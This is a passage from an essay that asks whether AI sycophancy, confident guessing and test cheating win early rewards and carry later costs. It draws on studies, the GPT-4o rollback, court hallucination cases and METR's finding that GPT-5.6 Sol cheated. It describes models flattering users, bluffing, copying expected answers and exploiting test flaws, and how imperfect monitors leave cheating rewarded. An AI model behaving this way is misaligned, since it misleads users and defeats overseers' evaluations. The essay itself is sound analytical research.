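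Models can also learn a bad habit from well-founded agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, training may reward agreement for good reasons and still leave the model with a general association between agreeing and being rewarded. Similarly, the small model in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues learned to follow wrong hints because following hints had often been rewarded.

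Developers also use AI judges in training, and the criteria they write for those judges can accidentally favour flattery. The Meta team searched a list of 3,602 values and chose 20 likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had a model write a grading guide for each value without mentioning flattery. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some with a guide that favoured the value and others with one that favoured its opposite.

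After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed when they should not have in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards the opposites. The difference was 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 points at step 500, so it was still growing when training ended. Three points is a small difference given that the values were picked to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that training can amplify an unintended leaning in the judge.

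### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew within days is the best-documented case of a leaning towards flattery in a real product. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

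The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up reward, so readers cannot tell how much that reward mattered.

OpenAI then reviewed the new version before release. The model generally did well on automated tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for flattery, and none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage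 it.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' unease against good test results and satisfied users, and it chose to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The company watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

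Flattery was plausibly rewarded early at two stages here. In training, the thumbs-up reward favoured agreeable answers, and at the release decision, the version that gave them had the better A/B test results. But users in that test judged the whole update, so they may have liked the fresher data or the better memory and put up with the flattery.

The timing of the cost doesn't fit antagonistic pleiotropy very well. Trouble appeared within three days, early enough to have a high selection weight, and selection removed the update. OpenAI reported that the model was behaving badly, but did not report that ratings fell or that people stopped using ChatGPT. The developer's judgment of the model's behavior is little evidence about users' trust. Milder flattery is the harder case because nobody complains about it in the first few days.

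### How much approval does flattery win?

Mild flattery is common in ordinary models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned to do, using 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human advisers did so in 39% of cases. According to the abstract, the models did so "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase, to about 58%, or an increase of 49 percentage points, to 88%.

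The paper's chart shows that the average difference of 49 (or 48, the figure the paper gives for this set of requests) is in percentage points, which the text leaves unclear. The bars show each model's difference from the human rate, and according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, these differences range from 38 to 55 percentage points. The average fits that range only if it is also in percentage points. On this measure, the models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

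The measure makes the result look slightly stronger because it leaves out answers that were neutral or only implicitly supportive. For a typical model, it uses 885 of the 3,027 requests. An earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, also gives explicit endorsements as a share of all requests. By that count, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did.

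The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer in every post. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The Decoder reports a range from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen. Models on the market therefore differ widely in how much they flatter, which gives selection variation to act on.

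Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how flattery affects people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In the live chats, participants who received flattering answers rated their own behaviour in the conflict as 25% more right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, at 43–62% and 21–28% respectively. In letters to the other party, 75% of people in the non-flattering groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering groups.

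Participants nonetheless preferred the flattering answers, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also reported 6–9% more trust in the model and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This is the kind of early gain the theory requires, but it consists of intentions stated immediately after a single session.

The comparison also rather favoured flattery. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have been reacting to being scolded as much as enjoying praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and say that in practice people often read neutral answers as approval.

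Developers usually start with a fairly agreeable model and decide whether to make it more or less agreeable, rather than choosing between a flattering model and a harsh one. Naveed and Fain came closer to testing that decision by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas through its system prompt. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement but was told to stay respectful. The baseline received no special instructions. The soft flatterer could still mention problems gently, while the hard flatterer put agreement first even when the user was wrong.

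| Persona | Accepts the user's framing of a social situation | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 50.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft flatterer | 58.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard flatterer | 71.6% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences between personas within each column are meaningful. All four personas did about equally well when nobody argued with them. The last column shows how often they gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The hard flatterer evidently still had the knowledge but lacked the tendency to stand by a correct answer.

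Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 0.7–0.8 points lower for respect than the other three personas and about half a point lower for satisfaction. People also trusted it half a point less than the baseline. But the flatterers did not score significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a gain of a quarter of a point.

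These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy in a separate test. Somebody discussing the four-day week would not have seen the model abandon a correct claim. The personas also differed in tone, and training a model for warmth can by itself increase flattery, so people may have rated the objective persona low partly because they disliked its manner. In a second study, 198 people used the personas' feedback on the easy task of revising two emails, and an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

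The early gain therefore seems to level off. A developer that selected on these ratings would push a blunt model towards the baseline, but would then have little reason to go further and no warning if it did. The hard flatterer scored about as well as the baseline, even though it held on to a correct answer less than a tenth of the time, so strong flattery could be introduced unnoticed with some other improvement that users liked. That may be how the GPT-4o update passed its A/B test, though OpenAI's account lacks the detail needed to check.

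People choose flattery over a neutral manner when they can compare the two directly, much as the yeast strains competed in one flask. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of a model, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

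The researchers used a second pass to strip any validating language from the neutral version, which made it less agreeable than an ordinary model. Their result is compatible with Naveed and Fain's. People dislike an assistant that agrees with them less than usual, but neither study shows that they want one that agrees more than usual. Developers have known about this dislike for some time. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained models to flatter users after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

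### Does trust fall later?

Someone who takes a chatbot's bad advice about an apology may happily keep using the chatbot, so the advice is not yet a late harm in the sense the theory needs. In the familiar story, users eventually realise the praise is empty and stop trusting the model.

Users can only lose trust in this way if they notice the flattery, and many apparently don't. According to Fortune (2026), participants in the *Science* study rated flattering and non-flattering answers as about equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that people may recognise a model as flattering without realising that it makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Similarly, in the earlier version of the study, 7% of participants who had talked to the flattering chatbot described it as unbiased or objective when writing freely about it, compared with 8% of the others.

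Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how even a perfectly rational user could miss the problem. A user might give a business plan even odds of being sound. Four in five relevant facts will favour the plan if it is sound, but only one in five will if it is unsound. Each favourable fact therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by four, and each unfavourable fact divides them by four.

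Suppose the plan is unsound. An honest adviser who gives the user five representative facts will give about one in favour and four against, which leaves the odds at 64 to 1 against the plan. If she mentions that she is inclined to think the plan sound, a flatterer picks facts as though it were, so she hears four in favour and one against, and her odds become 64 to 1 in favour. She has reasoned correctly from what she heard, and her only mistake was to assume that the facts were a fair sample.

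Another user with the opposite hunch would become just as sure that the plan was bad. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If people voice each hypothesis as often as the initial evidence warrants, and the chatbot supplies data to match, individuals grow more certain but the average belief across all of them stays exactly where it began.

In a test of this idea, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot chose sequences to fit their guesses. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, and participants' confidence rose about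 as much as it did when the chatbot was told to flatter.

Unlike in the game, where nothing ever exposes the chatbot, a real business may fail. Even then, its owner has to connect the failure with advice she received months earlier, when she could just as easily blame the economy or her partner. A late loss of trust is therefore possible, but there is no reason to assume it will happen.

Researchers have to follow people over time to see whether trust does fall. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Some talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and a control group had no AI conversations. The researchers chose personal situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

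Flattery remained appealing throughout the three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering model felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Their sense of being understood also grew faster than the neutral group's. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. About 16% of people in the AI groups dropped out, at similar rates for each version. This is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed as ordinary customers, because the researchers paid them a bonus to finish.

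The harm that did appear was to the users, who reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and it came from an exploratory measure. More importantly, this harm would not curb flattery, because people who find their friends less satisfying have, if anything, more reason to return to the chatbot.

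Three weeks is long enough to matter for a release decision. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a version that is still popular after three weeks is nearly a third of the way to its replacement. But three weeks is early in a market with yearly renewals, and too short for many kinds of advice to fail. The study's four primary outcomes did not include trust in the AI, so the evidence on trust is indirect. People who feel understood and keep wanting advice probably haven't lost much trust.

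Flattery may also get worse with use, even if the model itself doesn't change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. An assistant that builds up such a profile over months could therefore flatter a long-standing user more than a new one.

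This is a closer parallel to Williams's bone gene than anything in the single-session studies, because a fixed disposition has a different effect once its surroundings change. However, the experiment used synthetic users, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The chatbot in the three-week study had no memory of earlier sessions, so participants never encountered this version of the problem.

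The loss of trust is therefore still an assumption, though a reasonable one. In the earlier version of their study, Cheng and colleagues suggested that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, as they do when a confidant turns out to be insincere, but they left this as a question for future research. Naveed and Fain mention related work in which more agreement did not always bring more trust. To test the assumption properly, researchers would need to give people advice on decisions with clear outcomes, let them see the results over several months, and then offer them a choice between the flattering model and an ordinary one.

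Williams's formula gives a rough idea of how large the late loss would have to be to outweigh the early gain. Suppose flattery raised a model's chances by 13%, the increase in people's stated intention to use it again. This probably overstates the gain, because people who say they would use a model again don't always do so. The late loss would then have to exceed 0.13 / (1.13p), or about 0.115 / p, where p is the share of selection still to come when distrust sets in. If half remained, flattery would have to reduce the model's remaining chances by more than 23%. If only a tenth remained, even a complete loss would not be enough, since 1.13 × 0.9 is about 1.02, still a net gain.

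If users never come to distrust the model and no scandal forces the developer to act, there is no late loss. Flattery then spreads simply because people like it, and antagonistic pleiotropy doesn't help explain why.

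## Is confident guessing rewarded early and costly later?

Simple arithmetic gives the gain from confident guessing, meaning a definite answer from a model that is unsure, whereas the gain from flattery depends on what people like, so researchers have to ask them to measure it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement by a language model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model that had learned a wrong date would probably have repeated it, so three different dates look like guesses.

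### Why a guess never lowers the score

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right by luck. It will outscore a model that always answers "I don't know", but it will also make about 997 false statements, which the benchmark doesn't penalize.

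Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. These included the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader marks answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower under its grading guide than a fair answer with some invented details.

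Adding one good test for hallucinations may not change much. Suppose a model is unsure about a fifth of the questions on each of ten benchmarks and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of those correctly. Guessing adds 5 points out of 100 on each of the nine ordinary benchmarks and loses 10 points on the tenth, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. The model still averages 3.5 points more than it would by leaving those questions blank. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly", which a single test can fix because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

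All this shows what a developer would reward if it trained or chose models by such scores. It doesn't show how much weight developers give those scores, and the paper has no experiment on that.

### A penalty that makes abstention pay

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make models answer only when their chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the examiner sets k / (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

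k = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score of an answer is (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Best choice |
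|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Several Indian entrance exams use or have used penalties of this kind, as did the American SAT in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold and that the established benchmarks should adopt the rule. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

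### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, its grader separates wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt, so the information needed to spot a guesser is there. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will miss it, as a comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, makes plain:

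| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but made almost three times as many errors. For every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

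A penalty of more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer reverses the ranking. This corresponds to a threshold of 4%. With a penalty of one point, the two models score −4 and −51.

The models belong to different generations and differ in more than their readiness to guess, so this comparison isn't the AI equivalent of deleting one gene. OpenAI released the newer model, which guessed less, even though it was slightly less accurate on this test. Under the company's published rules for model behaviour, expressing uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Those rules also discouraged flattery, yet OpenAI still released the GPT-4o update. But here the company had measured the errors and could see how many more came with the extra two points.

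### Which benchmarks deduct points in 2026

The best-known current test that deducts points for wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals don't change it. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so the scoring matches Kalai's rule with a threshold of 50%.

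At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, ahead of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Ranked by accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 would be about nine points ahead of Carbon. If the scoring deducted 3 points for each wrong answer and neither model changed its behaviour, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

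A sharper example came in April 2026, on an earlier version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. A low rate is impressive only if the model also answers many questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows little and declines nearly every question it can't answer.

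Tests like this are still uncommon. Of the 37 individual evaluations listed by Artificial Analysis, only AA-Omniscience and a test of legal work have short descriptions that mention hallucinations. Many of the newer evaluations give an AI agent a long task, such as repairing software, and check whether the result works. Guessing is less likely to succeed on these tasks than on a multiple-choice exam, but an agent that hands over a broken result generally scores no worse than one that admits it is stuck.

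### Would models guess anyway?

Confident errors arise in pre-training, before any benchmark rewards them. A model can master spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen only once matter because their number is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

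The proof assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, and ordinary pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. A second, more general result in the paper uses the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences to sort true sentences from false ones. The model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly, so a model that makes few errors must be good at sorting. Neither result depends on how anyone later scores the model.

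In Williams's terms, pre-training is more like mutation than selection because it supplies the errors. The question is whether later training stages reward them or merely fail to remove them, as in mutation accumulation.

There is mixed evidence that the later stages of training reward confident guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that training on preference feedback has reduced some kinds of false statement, such as conspiracy theories.

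Experiments that change the reward are more informative. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common recipe that rewards a right answer, gives nothing for abstaining and deducts a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. One such method, TruthRL, sets the penalty equal to the reward, which teaches the model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. Another trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method aims to let one model follow any confidence threshold it is given, and training with it largely preserved the model's general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models, and changing the amount of credit moved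 models along a trade-off between accuracy and errors.

So the reward controls how much a model guesses, and the gain in accuracy and the errors rise and fall together. We can't tell from these experiments which reward made commercial models guess in the first place. Benchmarks and human preferences are both candidates. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and a scoring system trained on their choices learns the same preference. If human preferences do contribute, fixing the benchmarks would remove only part of the early gain from guessing.

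Users may also have good reasons to want a guess. Suppose a programmer asks which setting is causing an error. A right answer saves her an hour, and a wrong one wastes two minutes because she can try it at once. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1/30 of the reward for a right one, so the model should answer whenever its confidence is above about 3%. If a lawyer asks for a precedent, a right answer may save $200 of work and a wrong one may bring a $5,000 fine. The penalty is 25 times the reward, so the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 96%. A general chatbot serves both users, often without information about which one is asking. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user.

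Guessing is useful to the programmer and does no harm later. The lawyer's situation is the better place to look for later harm, and courts keep unusually good records of what goes wrong.

### Invented cases in court

The first prominent instance was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim in New York against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

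Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 712 entries at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398. In October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from American courts, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). About 587 of the American cases involved a lawyer and 885 people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred suspected and confirmed British cases in late October.

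Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI. They rise when more people use chatbots and when judges check more carefully, and they omit invented cases that nobody noticed. Not every entry is a guess about something the model didn't know. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations.

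Many people who represent themselves get only a warning, but the fines and fee awards in Vaquill's selection of 19 American cases range from $2,000 to $110,204. Lawyers can also face more serious penalties that aren't financial.

| Case | What the filing contained | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 | 15 nonexistent cases, and invented quotations from eight real authorities | $110,204 in penalties and fees; claims dismissed for good |
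| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York, February and October 2026 | 14 nonexistent cases out of 60 in one brief | client lost the case by default; lawyer to pay $38,878 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, June 2026 | several nonexistent cases, and false accounts of real ones | two lawyers fined $2,500 each and suspended for six months |
| *ARIH Québec c. Santé Québec*, Canada, April 2026 | five nonexistent authorities in an arbitrator's award | court annulled the award |

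In *Couvrette* the judge charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, which came to $15,500. The rest was the other side's legal fees. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. The Quebec case shows that the problem extends beyond advocates to arbitrators, whose awards are also professional work that both sides rely on.

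These consequences certainly come late. The default judgment in *Flycatcher* came eight months after the June 2025 brief. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, a developer would have replaced the model three times in between.

### Did the errors change which models people chose?

These errors count against guessing only if someone connects them with a particular model, which courts rarely do. Of the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, only four name a tool, and one of those lists "Claude or ChatGPT". In the rest, the court inferred that someone had used AI or did not identify the product. A lawyer could therefore learn almost nothing from these records about which tool is the least reliable.

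Judges also blame the lawyers rather than the AI. The *Flycatcher* judge wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing", but she objected to the lawyer's refusal to check its output. In this case, the lawyer and his client bore the consequences, not the developer of whatever model he used.

Switching to specialised legal tools would not reliably have prevented hallucinations. In a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots, but three of the four tools named in Charlotin's recent entries are products for lawyers.

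The main response has been to check the output. Courts have told lawyers to read every case they cite, and some have begun to require a statement that the authorities exist. Charlotin now offers an automatic reference checker. Checking works like the suppressor genes in Williams's theory, since a lawyer who verifies every citation can keep using a model that guesses.

Checking may already be reducing the number of cases. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Legal Reader counted 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, but both reports can be true if the peak came early in the year. Better models or a delay in recording recent decisions could also explain the fall. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying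 citations?* found no consistent decline in legal hallucinations across OpenAI's GPT models, which is some evidence against the idea that models simply improve with each generation.

Some developers have clearly begun to discourage guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate more than three times as high. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have made little difference because the rate covers only questions a model fails. Anthropic's models show no such trend. Fable 5.1's scores imply a rate of about 69%, far above Haiku's, although Haiku is a smaller model and the comparison is rough.

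Google's motive is unknown. It may have lost customers over invented facts, feared that it would, or just wanted to lead a new benchmark. Only the first would be the kind of late cost the theory requires, and nobody seems to have counted the lawyers or other users who changed models after an error. I would not infer such a cost from the court cases, because the people who suffered often kept using AI, and a few were caught again.

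The legal benchmark is the clearest sign that users' experience is influencing the tests. Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a version of its test that compares each piece of work with the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement but contains a material hallucination now gets no credit. An agent therefore has good reason not to add an invented precedent to a sound memo. But if it can't write a sound memo, an honest refusal scores zero, the same as a bluff that the judges catch, and they might not catch it.

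## Is gaming the tests rewarded early and costly later?

Test gaming means raising the score without doing the task, as when an AI agent asked to repair a program finds the file of expected answers and copies them. Guessing is different because it is still an attempt to answer the question. Developers can also game tests, for example by entering a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and releasing another. Training can build a tendency to cheat into a model's weights, but a developer's choice of which version to enter may not affect the released model at all.

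### How training strengthens a cheat

If the scoring system used in reinforcement learning can't distinguish a copied answer from an honest one, training makes both more likely. Cheating then becomes more common at a rate that depends on how much more reward it gets than honest work.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task. Its honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and its cheats 80% of the time. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its average reward, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows eightfold per round. Cheating rises from 1% of attempts to about 7%, then 39%, then 84%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. If honest attempts also succeed 80% of the time, cheating has no advantage and stays at 1%. If the task is impossible, only cheating is rewarded, so every reward strengthens it.

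OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it raised the question of whether this was allowed and then moved on. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found that models cheated even when they recognised in their reasoning that users wouldn't want it.

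Monitoring the model and giving no reward for cheats that are caught can discourage cheating on tasks the model sometimes solves, but an imperfect monitor still leaves cheating rewarded on impossible tasks. Suppose the monitor catches nine cheats in ten, and the tenth earns the full point. Cheating then earns 0.1 points on average. Honest work earns 0.2 on a task the model can solve one time in five, so training discourages cheating there. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so training still favors cheating.

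The developer can fix this by deducting more than a ninth of a point for each cheat it catches, or by giving credit to a model that reports that the task can't be done. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Like the penalties for confident guessing, this makes an honest "I can't" score higher than a bluff. But training still rewards the cheats that the monitor misses.

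### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) distinguishes this from how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

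In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

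| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

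The table gives some idea of how much careless scoring could reward cheating. Sol's horizon would be at least 24 times as long if every cheat counted as a success as it would be if every cheat counted as a failure. This exaggerates the gain from cheating, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared, METR also judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

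The early gain also depends on who scores the test. METR usually counts a cheat as a failure, so cheating could only lower Sol's score. Transformer reports that Sol's score of 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A developer that chose its models by METR's score would therefore select against cheating. METR tested Sol after training, so the result can't show how often OpenAI's own scoring systems had rewarded Sol for cheating. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

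OpenAI released Sol to the public despite its known tendency to cheat. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. In Williams's terms, punishing only visible cheating could favour cheating whose harm is discovered later, when selection against it is weaker.

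### Picking the best of 27 versions

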